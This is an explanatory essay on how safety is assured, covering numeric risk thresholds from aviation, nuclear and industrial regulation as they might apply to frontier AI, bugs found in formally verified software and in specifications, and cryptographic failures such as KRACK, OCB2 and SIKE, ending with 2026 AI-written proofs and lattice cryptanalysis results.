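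The last figure is based partly on a comparison with older aeroplanes, which complicates the contrast with the comparable-risk argument. Regulators began with the accident record, in which serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They decided that new aeroplanes should do no worse, which allowed one accident from system failures per 10 million flight hours. Then they assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aeroplane has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and allotted each an equal share of that limit, or one per billion flight hours.

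In addition to the number, regulators require that no single failure, however unlikely, should cause a catastrophe. This limit on the design protects passengers if an engineer's estimate of a component's failure rate is wrong.

IEC 61508 sets its failure limits at four safety integrity levels, which apply to the equipment that keeps a hazard under control.

| Safety integrity level | In continuous or frequent use: fewer than one dangerous failure per | If rarely needed: fewer than one failure per |
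|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 hours | 10 demands |
| 2 | 1 million hours | 100 demands |
| 3 | 10 million hours | 1,000 demands |
| 4 | 100 million hours | 10,000 demands |

Engineers choose the level by working backwards from the harm. Suppose a chemical tank would overflow once in 10 years without protection, and the company and its regulator will tolerate an overflow once in 20,000 years. The automatic shut-off may fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which requires level 3. If houses are built nearby and an overflow could kill ten times as many people, the company and regulator might tolerate one only every 200,000 years. The same shut-off on the same tank would then need to meet level 4. The standard defines the levels, but people have to decide how much risk is tolerable.

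Nuclear regulators have made that decision explicitly. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident, for people living near a nuclear power plant, should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. It set a similar goal for deaths from cancer. Other accidents killed roughly 5 in every 10,000 Americans a year, so the first goal is equivalent to a risk of about one in 2 million a year. The Commission's staff also use benchmarks for the plant itself, of one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation and one large early release of radioactive material per 100,000 years.

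These goals compare nuclear power with risks people already live with, but allow it to add no more than a thousandth to those risks. A supporter of the strong version would have to explain why a reactor should meet that standard while an AI system that could do as much damage need only be as safe as whatever it is compared with.

If the tolerable frequency of accidents falls in proportion to the deaths they cause, an accident that kills 100 people may happen a tenth as often as one that kills 10, and each kind causes the same average number of deaths. Dutch planners long used a stricter guideline for hazardous industrial sites. The frequency of accidents killing *N* or more people was to stay below 1 in 1,000 per year, divided by *N*². That allows an accident with at least 10 deaths once in 100,000 years, and one with at least 100 deaths once in 10 million years.

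One reason for such a steep curve is that a community may recover from many small accidents but not from a single enormous one. This is also a problem for Starr's argument that society finds acceptable levels of risk by trial and error, because society can't learn from a disaster it doesn't survive.

### Thresholds for AI

Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. They argue that some AI systems may soon be at least as critical to safety as aircraft or nuclear plants, and should meet standards at least as strict. Above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to show that their systems meet those standards.

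A limit of one catastrophe per billion hours can't simply be applied to AI. If 100 million people each used an AI system for an hour a day, they would use it for about 36 billion hours a year, and the limit would allow about 36 catastrophes a year. An AI threshold for very large harms would have to apply to all use of a system combined, or perhaps to all systems together.

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung discussed such thresholds in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). For example, a threshold might be that an AI system must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the probability that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. They considered risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do, but harder to evaluate reliably. So they recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set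 capability thresholds, and rely mainly on capability thresholds when making decisions.

Developers' early frameworks tended to take a similar approach. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, introduced in 2023, sort models by dangerous capability. Dalrymple and colleagues describe them as a kind of safety integrity level, but the resemblance is loose because a safety integrity level comes with a failure rate and these levels did not. The third level covers systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with tools such as search engines and textbooks. This definition compares AI systems with earlier tools, but by the danger the systems add rather than by how well their safeguards work.

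OpenAI's framework of April 2025 defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It required safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, but it did not specify what probability counts as sufficient, which an aviation regulator would want to know.

One practical reason to avoid the number is that nobody may be able to show that a system meets it. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no test programme can directly confirm the target for catastrophic aircraft failures. For worn or broken parts, engineers can combine the measured failure rates of many components. That method doesn't work for design errors in software, and aviation regulators ask for a more demanding development process where an error would have worse consequences, rather than a failure rate.

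The difficulty is greatest for the largest harms. If someone extended the Dutch guideline to a million deaths, which its designers never intended, it would allow one such event in a million billion years. The universe is about 14 billion years old. Any analysis that arrived at so small a probability would be far more likely to contain a mistake than the event would be to happen.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that developers could reach stronger figures by combining safeguards. If two independent detectors each miss at most one attack in *n*, at most one attack in *n*² will get past both. But Littlewood and Rushby's reactor example shows why independence is hard to assume.

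Supporters of a harm-based bar can accept all this and still hold that the burden belongs to the developer. If nobody can show that a catastrophic failure is rare enough, the developer can withhold the system or make the failure less harmful. The hospital can't show that its assistant will leak records less than once in a million years, but it can give the assistant access to only one patient's file at a time. An attacker who gets through would then reach one file instead of a million, and the hospital could justify that limit without knowing how often attacks succeed.

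## Bugs that verified software still contains

The one-file limit on the hospital's assistant is itself software, and a bug in it could give the assistant access to the other files. A proof would make such a bug less likely, though it's hard to quantify how much less. Several people have searched for bugs in proved software and published the results. They found bugs in every project they examined, mostly in the code around the proofs, and the rest in the specifications, the proofs or the tools.

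### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

A distributed system spreads one job over several computers. A bank might keep the same balances on five servers so that it can carry on when one breaks. The servers follow a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages, which must keep the copies consistent even when messages go missing or a machine crashes halfway through an update. Programmers often get these protocols wrong, which makes the protocols good candidates for proof.

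In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research systems with proved protocols (IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar) and found 16 bugs. They read the source code and specifications, disrupted the network and file system to see how the servers responded, and checked whether each system had bugs already found in the others or in unverified systems. They didn't look for faults in the operating system, the hardware or the core of the proof checkers.

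| System | Interface code | Specification | Verification tools | Proved protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The interface code, which Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, connects the verified protocol to the network, the disk and the operating system. Five of its 11 bugs involved sending and receiving messages, three involved recovering from a crash, and three appeared when one server fell behind the others.

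One of Verdi's bugs shows how ordinary these mistakes were. Verdi received requests over TCP, the usual method of sending data across the internet, which may deliver a single request in several pieces. The interface code was written as if every request would arrive whole. When only the first piece arrived, the server tried to parse it as a complete request, failed, and crashed.

Chapar's protocol was designed and proved correct for a network that never loses or repeats a message, but its interface code sent messages by UDP, which can do both. If a shop changed a price from £10 to £12 and the network then delivered the old £10 message a second time, Chapar could change the price back to £10.

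Two of the three tool bugs could make IronFleet's verification framework accept an incorrect program, and the third stopped verification from working. An interface bug that crashes a server on a split request will affect users sooner or later. The first two tool bugs are latent flaws in the guarantee, because they do no damage until somebody gives the tool an incorrect program.

The parts that contained the bugs were typically a few hundred lines of code, a tiny fraction of everything the guarantees depended on. Their small size makes them practical to test, and Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools that automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

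The researchers spent more than eight months looking specifically for bugs in the proved protocols and found none. They contrast this with mature unverified systems, which have many known protocol bugs. This is good evidence that the proofs helped, but it doesn't show how much. The bugs in the unverified systems came from existing reports, not from a similar eight-month search. The three verified systems were also research prototypes, so their interface code had probably seen less use than a commercial product's.

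Fonseca and colleagues mention the seL4 kernel as an earlier success of formal verification but did not test it. A similar search of seL4 should begin with the parts that its developers assume are correct, such as the start-up code. A fault there could compromise a whole machine without contradicting any theorem. A fault in the part that the proof covers would be much more surprising, because it would mean that the specification, the proof checker or the model of the machine was wrong. Anyone reading seL4's defect reports has to separate these two kinds of fault, because a buyer could learn little about the proof from a combined total.

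### A proved compression library and the code beneath it

In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan looked for bugs in lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems guarantees that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original data. The theorem covers only files that lean-zip made itself, so it doesn't apply to the damaged or malicious files an attacker would send.

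In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me), Gopinathan describes having an AI agent, Claude, search for bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs and watching for crashes. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation, in case Claude gave up early on learning that the code was supposed to have no bugs. Over about 19 hours, Claude ran 16 fuzzers, for a total of 105,823,818 runs. It also wrote 48 hostile files by hand, based on past flaws in zlib.

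None of this produced a memory error in the proved code. It did produce two bugs elsewhere.

The first bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved anything. An archive records the size of its contents, and lean-zip used that figure without comparing it with the actual size of the file. A small file with an enormous recorded size made the program try to allocate more memory than the computer had, and it crashed. The ordinary unzip program checks the figure first.

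The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program needs. When a program requested an extremely large array, the runtime could miscalculate and allocate far too little memory, so incoming data overwrote adjacent memory. When Gopinathan wrote, the bug affected every released version of Lean 4 and a fix was pending. It was a possible common-cause failure, because every Lean program that used such arrays relied on the same faulty routine, even if the program itself had been proved correct.

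The overflow didn't make any of lean-zip's theorems false, because they cover functions as Lean defines them, not the runtime that executes them on a real machine. A server that opens a file that triggers the overflow can still be harmed.

People can also easily lose track of which code a proof covers. Gopinathan describes the stripped-down code as purely the verified part, but then reports that it included an archive reader with no theorems about it.

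### The argument over libcrux

A public dispute arose in 2026 over what the proofs cover in libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) counts 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs, with nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi, who calls Cryspen "CE Labs", works at Symbolic Software, which sells cryptographic audits.

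Kobeissi submitted the first version of the paper on 5 February 2026 and kept adding to it until the last of 16 revisions on 25 June. The February version listed six vulnerabilities, one of which somebody else had reported in November 2025.

Cryspen's chief research scientist, Bhargavan, replied on 12 February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). Bhargavan agreed that libcrux had contained several bugs and described two of them. Bhargavan admitted introducing the first, which was in fallback code for particular types of processor. The second was in an unverified wrapper around older code. But Bhargavan wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" and invited anyone who knew of one to report it.

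Bhargavan also described the record of HACL*, an older verified library that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers wrote 245,000 lines in F*, a language designed for proofs, and tools turned these into 135,000 lines of C and assembly. A further 1,800 lines of C, just over 1% of the output, are unproved connecting code. In nine years of use, the developers twice found mistakes in the specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs. More often, users found bugs in the connecting code, for instance when they ran the library on a type of computer that the developers hadn't tested. Bhargavan doesn't say how many bugs there were.

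Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* reports three errors, all in libcrux's version of ML-KEM, an encryption standard meant to resist quantum computers.

The first error is a wrong number in the specification. ML-KEM compresses values by dividing by 3,329 and rounding to the nearest whole number. A standard way to do this is to add half the divisor before dividing, then round down, so compression adds 1,664. Decompression divides by a power of two, such as 16, so it should add half of that, which is 8. The specification also added 1,664 here. Decompressing the value 1 with a divisor of 16 should give (3,329 + 8) ÷ 16, which rounds down to 208, but the specification gave (3,329 + 1,664) ÷ 16, which rounds down to 312.

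In the second error, the specification for encryption left out a conversion step, so it added numbers in two incompatible forms. The third error was a false statement in a proof, which said that certain values would always be 0 or 1 when they could range from 0 to 4,095. A proof checker would normally reject this statement, but the project's default settings made the checker accept the proofs in slow modules without checking them. Symbolic Software found no automated run that changed the setting.

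The fourth error Kobeissi reports is in the specification of multiplication for ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. It isn't in Symbolic Software's reply and was added in a later revision of the paper. Bhargavan's post therefore predates all four claims about specifications and proofs, so it can't answer any of them. The post also omits four of the six February vulnerabilities, as Symbolic Software complains. One of those four could make hpke-rs reuse a number that must be different for every message, which can expose the messages.

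These three examples don't contradict Bhargavan's sentence if "verified code" means running code whose proof a checker has accepted. By Symbolic Software's own account, the program calculated correctly in both places where the ML-KEM specification was wrong. The false statement about values of 0 and 1 was in a proof, and Symbolic Software doesn't report that the code gave wrong answers there either.

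Cryspen's status page listed the module with the false statement as fully verified, but no automated run had put its proof through the checker, so the module had no machine-checked proof. A customer would probably have taken "fully verified" to mean more than that. Bhargavan writes in his post that every change must pass verification again before it goes into the library, which is hard to reconcile with settings that skip the slow modules. Symbolic Software has the stronger argument on this point.

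The errors in unverified code seem to have done more practical damage. According to Kobeissi, one of them caused real decryption failures in the part of the messaging app Signal that protects messages against future quantum computers. Kobeissi also compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic code and found the same types of failure in both, but the projects differed greatly in how carefully they documented their proofs and ran them automatically.

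In a later paper, *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) built five deliberately flawed programs that passed their tests and went through Cryspen's translation tool without a warning. The programs show what the tool could miss, but they aren't bugs found in libcrux.

### What the AI-written proofs of late 2026 cover

Until recently, little software had been formally verified because each proof took experts years to write. That changed in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem.

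The work started from existing fuzz tests in Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which are small programs that each pass an input to some of a library's functions and check for a crash. Anthropic and Theorem turned each test into a statement about every input. Claude wrote the proofs, and the Rocq proof checker verified them. The theorems cover all inputs up to 64 megabytes, whereas Gopinathan's 106 million runs wouldn't have been enough to try every possible four-byte file.

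EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs for 239 test programs across the 123 libraries. For each program, the theorem guarantees that it will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The theorem applies to a program that does one thing at a time and contains all its library code, running on a model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory.

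The proof doesn't cover functions that the test program never calls, and it mostly doesn't cover whether the library does its job. An image library that turned every photograph upside down could still satisfy a theorem that it never crashes. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site OpenNET, adds that the proofs don't deal with several threads running at once, libraries that a program loads as it starts, or hardware faults.

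Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic and Theorem acknowledging that most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors, not RISC-V, and with a different standard C library, glibc. These differences make proofs much harder. One routine for comparing two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the version Anthropic and Theorem worked on, but 316, with 45 jumps, in the glibc version Leip's team worked on.

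Leip and colleagues proved a property of a complete x86 program, from start to exit. They assumed one particular model of processor and no interference from outside the program. Their theorem also permits the program to crash or get stuck during start-up, before it reaches its main task, which a reader might not expect after hearing only that a whole program had been proved from end to end.

In a few cases, Anthropic's project proved more than the absence of crashes. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it matched a formal description of Python's behavior. The team then ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both this interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, leaving roughly 850 programs on which they differed.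 All the differences were known edge cases, but the test is a rare measurement of how often a proved program differs from the one it is supposed to imitate.

Google DeepMind's proof about Signal, published three weeks after Anthropic's, concerns secrecy rather than crashes. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean. The proofs show, among other things, that someone who steals a user's keys can't read earlier messages, and that a conversation can become secure again after a break-in. They apply to machine code for 64-bit Arm processors, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

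They do have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. That is far fewer than 6.5 million, but many more than the few hundred lines of interface code in which Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs. The 26,000 lines and the few hundred aren't strictly comparable, because a description of a processor's instructions serves for every program that runs on it, and other people can test it against real chips.

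*Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), which announced the work, describes it as verifying the core cryptographic protections in Signal. The proofs cover less than a Signal user might guess from that. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), they cover a small test program that uses Signal's code to set up a conversation between two people and exchange messages. They exclude the rest of Signal's code library and the generation of keys. If a phone produced predictable keys, an eavesdropper might read every message even though the theorems still held.

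The proofs also assume that the underlying encryption methods are strong. For most of the properties, the detailed mathematical analysis covers only attackers with ordinary computers. A separate, more abstract proof covers the secrecy of the opening exchange against a future quantum computer.

To test whether their theorems would have caught real mistakes, the DeepMind team put two historical bugs back into the code and proved that each altered program violated one of the security theorems. This is a useful check on a specification, because a theorem that still held for the broken program would have been too weak. Two bugs are a small sample, though, and the team knew about both beforehand.

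A proof about machine code also covers only one compiled version of a program. Bhargavan's faulty fallback code never ran on the modern Arm machines used for testing, and a proof about a program built for such a machine might well have missed it too.

### From bug counts to a rate

Put side by side, the four searches give a strikingly uniform result.

| Search | Proved code that broke its specification | Flaws in specifications, proofs and tools | Flaws in unproved code |
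|---|---|---|---|
| Fonseca and colleagues, three distributed systems | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Gopinathan, lean-zip | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Bhargavan, nine years of HACL* | 0 | 2 | Several, no total given |
| Kobeissi, libcrux and hpke-rs | 0 | 4 | 9 |

Excluding the HACL* bugs, which weren't counted, the total is 33 flaws, two-thirds of them in unproved code. A valid proof rules out the kind of bug counted in the column of zeros, as long as the proof checker and the model of the machine are right. The zeros are therefore mainly evidence that the checkers and models were correct in these projects. They don't show that the failure rate is zero or that the programs did what people wanted. HACL*'s developers, for example, had to correct code that matched a mistaken specification.

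The other columns are hard to turn into rates because the result depends so much on the denominator. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three systems, or about five per system. Those systems contain 108,000 lines of code and proof, which gives one bug per 6,750 lines. If the parts containing the bugs came to 500 lines in each system, the rate would be one bug per 94 lines.

Gopinathan's test looks more promising because it has a definite number of runs. If every run had been an independent draw from the inputs lean-zip will meet in use, no failures in 106 million would put the rate of memory errors in the proved code below about one in 35 million, with 95% confidence. But fuzzers vary earlier inputs instead of drawing fresh ones, and an attacker's file isn't a random draw either. The same test also found the overflow in the runtime, which a user would have to count when judging how safe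 lean-zip is.

The choice of targets also affects how many bugs are found. Fonseca and colleagues studied prototypes, and Kobeissi studied a library that its makers still call a pre-release, so both may have found more bugs than a search of mature verified products would. HACL*'s record comes from one of its developers and depends on users noticing and reporting problems, so it may undercount its bugs. Anthropic's 123 libraries are those whose proofs succeeded, and the company also published specifications for programs it couldn't prove. People are also less likely to publish a search that finds nothing.

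The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of a control group, meaning similar unverified software that somebody examined equally hard. Anthropic's project comes closest to providing one. OpenNET reports that while trying to prove software libraries safe, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading a common file format. Nobody has yet searched the proved versions equally hard to see how many bugs remain.

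A fair comparison wouldn't be very hard to arrange. Someone could give the same AI agent 19 hours with ordinary zlib, again without telling it whether the code was verified, and count the bugs it finds. Repeating this for several pairs of programs that do the same job, one verified and one not, would give a first estimate of how much verification reduces the number of bugs. Measuring how much it reduces harm would still require a record of real attacks.

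## Specification errors and false assumptions

The hospital could have a valid proof of its one-file limit and still lose a million records. Suppose the specification requires that the assistant never has more than one patient's file open. The assistant could satisfy this and still open a million files, as long as it closed each one before opening the next. The programmers wanted to limit it to one file per task, but they only limited how many files it could have open at once.

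This error is harder to find than the ones in libcrux, where anyone can notice a wrong number by comparing the specification with a published encryption standard. The hospital has no published standard, so it can only compare the specification with what its staff had in mind.

### Why a proof can't check what the author meant

A proof relates formal statements to each other, and an intention isn't a formal statement, so no proof can show that a specification matches what the programmers intended. If they wrote their intention down more exactly and proved that the specification matched it, the exact version would be a second specification, and someone would have to judge whether it matched what they meant. Any further specification would need the same judgement.

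*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker et al., 2026) illustrates specification errors with a sorting routine. The specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. Given the list 3, 1, 2, a correct program returns 1, 2, 3. But a program that always returns an empty list also meets the specification, because nothing in an empty list is out of order, and so does a program that always returns 5, 6. A proof checker would correctly accept a proof that any of the three programs meets the specification.

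A sorting specification that only requires the output to be in order can be repaired by requiring it to contain the same items as the input. If that only means that every item in either list appears somewhere in the other, a program may turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The specification has to require that each item appear the same number of times in both lists. This leaves only one correct output for a list of numbers, but if a hospital sorts patients by surname, it still leaves open which of two Smiths comes first and where Ångström goes. Whether those gaps matter depends on how the hospital uses the list.

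Nobody can prove that a specification is right in this sense, but people can find errors in it by looking for an absurd program that satisfies it, such as the one that returns an empty list. Google DeepMind's team did something similar when it put old bugs back into Signal's code to see whether the theorems still held.

### Vacuous specifications

A specification is vacuous if it holds only because the situation it describes never arises. "Every unicorn in the hospital has a bed" is true of any hospital without unicorns. Such a specification rules out nothing. The sorting specification was weak but not vacuous, since it still ruled out a program that returns 3, 1, 2.

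Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example from a test of AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean. The testers supplied the false claim that if 3*ˣ* = 5, then 3*ˣ*⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 5 × 9 = 45). An AI system translated it with *x* as a whole number. No whole-number power of 3 equals 5, so the condition is impossible and Lean will accept a proof of the false claim.

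The same thing happens in industrial software. *Verifying Verified Code* (Priya, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) re-examined a C library from Amazon Web Services that supports many of the company's other products, including its encryption toolkit. Amazon's engineers had written 169 small proofs covering more than 20,000 lines of code, using CBMC, a tool that considers every possible execution up to a size limit. Priya and colleagues spent a year moving the proofs to a different tool and checking whether the specifications made sense.

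They describe seven bugs. Six were in the specifications or the code that supported the proofs, and one was in the library itself.

One specification for a function that swaps two items in a queue contained a check that could never run, because an engineer had written "and" instead of "or". In simplified form, the check applied only when a number *a* was both less than *b* − 5 and at least *b* + 5. If *b* is 20, *a* would have to be both below 15 and at least 25.

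Amazon relied on code review and coverage reports, which list the lines the tool reached, to catch such mistakes. The report showed that the check never ran, but apparently nobody noticed, and the bug stayed for at least two years. Priya and colleagues explain that a line can go unreached for harmless reasons, so there is no obvious way to decide how much coverage is enough. They instead used vacuity detection, which tests whether any execution can reach each check. This gives a yes-or-no answer, although their version still raised false alarms when the compiler duplicated or deleted code.

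Another bug was in the specification of a function that multiplies two numbers and reports an error if the product is too large to store. The specification checked whether the *sum* was too large. If the largest number the computer can store is 255, then 100 × 3 is too large but 100 + 3 isn't. The mistake stayed hidden because the engineers, to save computing time, had restricted one of the numbers to zero or the largest possible value. With those values, whenever the product is too large, the sum is too.

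Amazon corrected the specification, but the correction arguably created a new problem. During verification, the library replaces its own multiplication with a function built into CBMC, so the corrected proof compares CBMC with itself and doesn't check any code that customers run.

A similar substitution hid the bug in the library. A function that tests whether a block of memory contains only zeros broke a rule of the C language, but CBMC had always analysed a stand-in for it. Priya and colleagues don't know whether the bug affects the library in use.

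Six specification bugs in 169 proofs is about one for every 28, but this understates how many proofs were affected. Some of the bugs were in definitions that many proofs shared, and after Priya and colleagues reported one of these, Amazon reviewed all its CBMC proofs and fixed numerous other problems. None of the six turned out to be hiding a bug in the running code, so they were only latent flaws in the guarantee.

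### Three failures in cryptography

A security proof in cryptography usually shows that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a problem that experts believe is extremely hard. The guarantee holds only if the model of what attackers can do is realistic, the argument is correct, and the problem really is hard. Each of these conditions has failed in a well-known scheme.

The problem with WPA2, the system that protected most Wi-Fi traffic in the 2010s, was the model used to prove it secure. When a laptop joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the router, called the handshake, to agree on a key. It then encrypts its traffic with the key and a counter, which must never repeat while the key is in use. In 2005 researchers published a proof that the handshake produces a secret key. Others had proved the encryption secure, provided the counter never repeats.

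In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens announced KRACK, an attack on Wi-Fi that made a device install the same key a second time. This reset the encryption counter to zero, so its values repeated and an eavesdropper could decrypt messages. The security proofs for the handshake and the encryption both remained valid. Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) concludes that researchers had studied each closely, but apparently nobody had studied the two in combination. The post also criticises the Wi-Fi standard because researchers found it hard to obtain and because it described the handshake partly in fragments of pseudocode.

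*Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, by the formal verification company Galois, defends the original proofs, which deliberately left out the behaviour that KRACK exploits. Galois is more concerned about how researchers advertise their results. In its view, researchers fear that a narrow theorem will seem dull, so they announce that they "have proved this protocol secure", and readers stop looking for problems in the parts the theorem leaves out.

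The IEEE, which maintains the standard, adopted a countermeasure to KRACK, but in 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens bypassed both it and the one they had suggested themselves. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, then built the first model detailed enough to show KRACK. It included the handshake, the encryption and a power-saving sleep mode, because the attacks had exploited interactions between such features. They proved that certain later countermeasures are sufficient in that model. Their proof came fifteen years after the first one and covers only the design, not the software in any particular router.

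OCB2 is a mode of operation, a method for encrypting long messages with a cipher that handles only short blocks, and it should also reveal any tampering. It dates from 2004 and entered an international standard, ISO/IEC 19772, in 2009. It came with a security proof, but the proof was wrong, and OCB2 turned out to be insecure. The proof used a theorem about one of OCB2's components. That theorem holds only if the rest of the scheme satisfies certain restrictions, and OCB2 didn't always satisfy them.

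Minematsu (2018) presented the break of OCB2, joint work with Akiko Inoue, in *An Analysis of Parallelizable Authenticated Encryption*. The two had been rereading the proof for educational purposes when they noticed a tiny gap. They believed the design was sound and tried several times to close the gap, but instead found a way to forge messages. Less than three weeks after they published, another researcher announced how to recover entire messages. The standards body began removing OCB2. The attacks didn't work on its relatives OCB1 and OCB3, although OCB3's proof later turned out to have a smaller flaw.

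A proof checker would probably have prevented this failure, because it doesn't let anyone use a theorem without first showing that the theorem's conditions hold. It wouldn't have prevented KRACK, because the argument about the handshake was correct for what it covered.

SIKE was a method for two computers to agree on a secret key that even a quantum computer shouldn't be able to find. It failed because its designers relied on a false assumption, that a particular problem about maps between elliptic curves was too hard for any computer to solve. The problem had withstood about ten years of study, and one analysis had concluded that it was harder in practice than its proposers claimed.

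In the summer of 2022, NIST chose SIKE as one of four candidates for further evaluation as a standard. About four weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that needed no quantum computer. *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) reports that their program broke the smallest version in less than an hour and the largest in about 20 hours. Microsoft, one of the project's partners, now warns on its web page *Post-Quantum Cryptography Team SIDH / SIKE* that SIKE is insecure and that nobody should use it.

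### The lattice results of November 2026

The assumption behind NIST's main post-quantum standards has weakened, but the standards have survived. ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, rely on the difficulty of solving problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Both use module lattices, whose repeating structure makes the calculations faster but may help an attacker.

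Some cryptographers already distrusted such structure. In June 2026 the cr.yp.to blog criticised a 2012 paper that claimed "very strong hardness guarantees" for a related problem. The paper's proof assumes that certain problems about "ideal lattices" are hard, and the blog argues that no expert would now advocate relying on that assumption. If the blog is right, the proof gives little reason for confidence in schemes based on the related problem, but that doesn't mean anyone can break them.

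AI systems have also begun to find weaknesses in candidate schemes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack from July that significantly weakened HAWK, another lattice-based signature scheme. According to qtonicquantum's *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS*, HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review, and its designers withdrew it 17 hours after the attack became public. The designers had received the details in June.

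On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers of results by an internal Claude model. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one describes a new quantum attack on module lattices, while the other three support the security of lattice-based systems. The most detailed outside review is *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG).

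The number of steps the new attack needs grows far more slowly with the size of the problem than cryptographers had believed it would. If *n* measures the size of each structured component of the lattice, and the number of components stays fixed, the attack takes roughly *n*^(*c* log *n*) steps for some constant *c*. In a simplified example with *c* = 1 and base-2 logarithms, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 increases the number of steps from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. For an attack that takes 2*ⁿ* steps, the same doubling increases the number from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹².

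The real attack needs far more computation than that at the sizes people use. CIRG estimates that it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, against even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The best earlier attacks need far less computation, and they are already far beyond practical reach. The standards also keep *n* at 256 and increase security by adding components, so they don't grow in the way that gives the new attack its advantage.

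The general belief about how hard these problems become for quantum computers as *n* grows was wrong, but the belief that nobody can break the standards at their present sizes still stands. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also finds that the new algorithms don't break lattice-based cryptography. After assessing the results, NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remains confident in its standards, and it urged organisations to adopt them faster.

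CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon but doesn't know whether they will make the standards easier to break. It still recommends moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. But it advises users to choose the highest security level they can support and to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that one mistaken assumption doesn't expose everything.

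That advice addresses a common-cause failure that no proof about code can prevent. If the assumption behind ML-KEM failed completely, a perfectly verified implementation would still compute the correct outputs, but neither it nor any other product that relied on ML-KEM alone would protect anything.

Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report a joint statement by US agencies on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Until the details are published, outsiders can't tell whether an assumption has failed or a safety margin has shrunk.

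### How many standards have failed?

Nobody appears to have published a failure rate for standardised cryptographic schemes, and only partial data exist. ISO/IEC 19772 contained six schemes, according to Minematsu, and one of them, OCB2, failed. That is about 17%, but even if the six were a random selection from all standardised schemes, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate would run from under 1% to 64%. They aren't a random selection, since anyone looking for a standard that contains a failure will find one like this.

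The failure rate calculated from SIKE depends on which candidates are counted. SIKE was one of nine methods for agreeing on keys in NIST's third round and one of four candidates in the fourth, as Cryptomathic's *NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography* notes, so the rate is 11% or 25%. Neither figure is a failure rate for standards, because SIKE never became one. NIST's evaluation is partly meant to expose flawed schemes before people depend on them, and both SIKE and HAWK failed during it.

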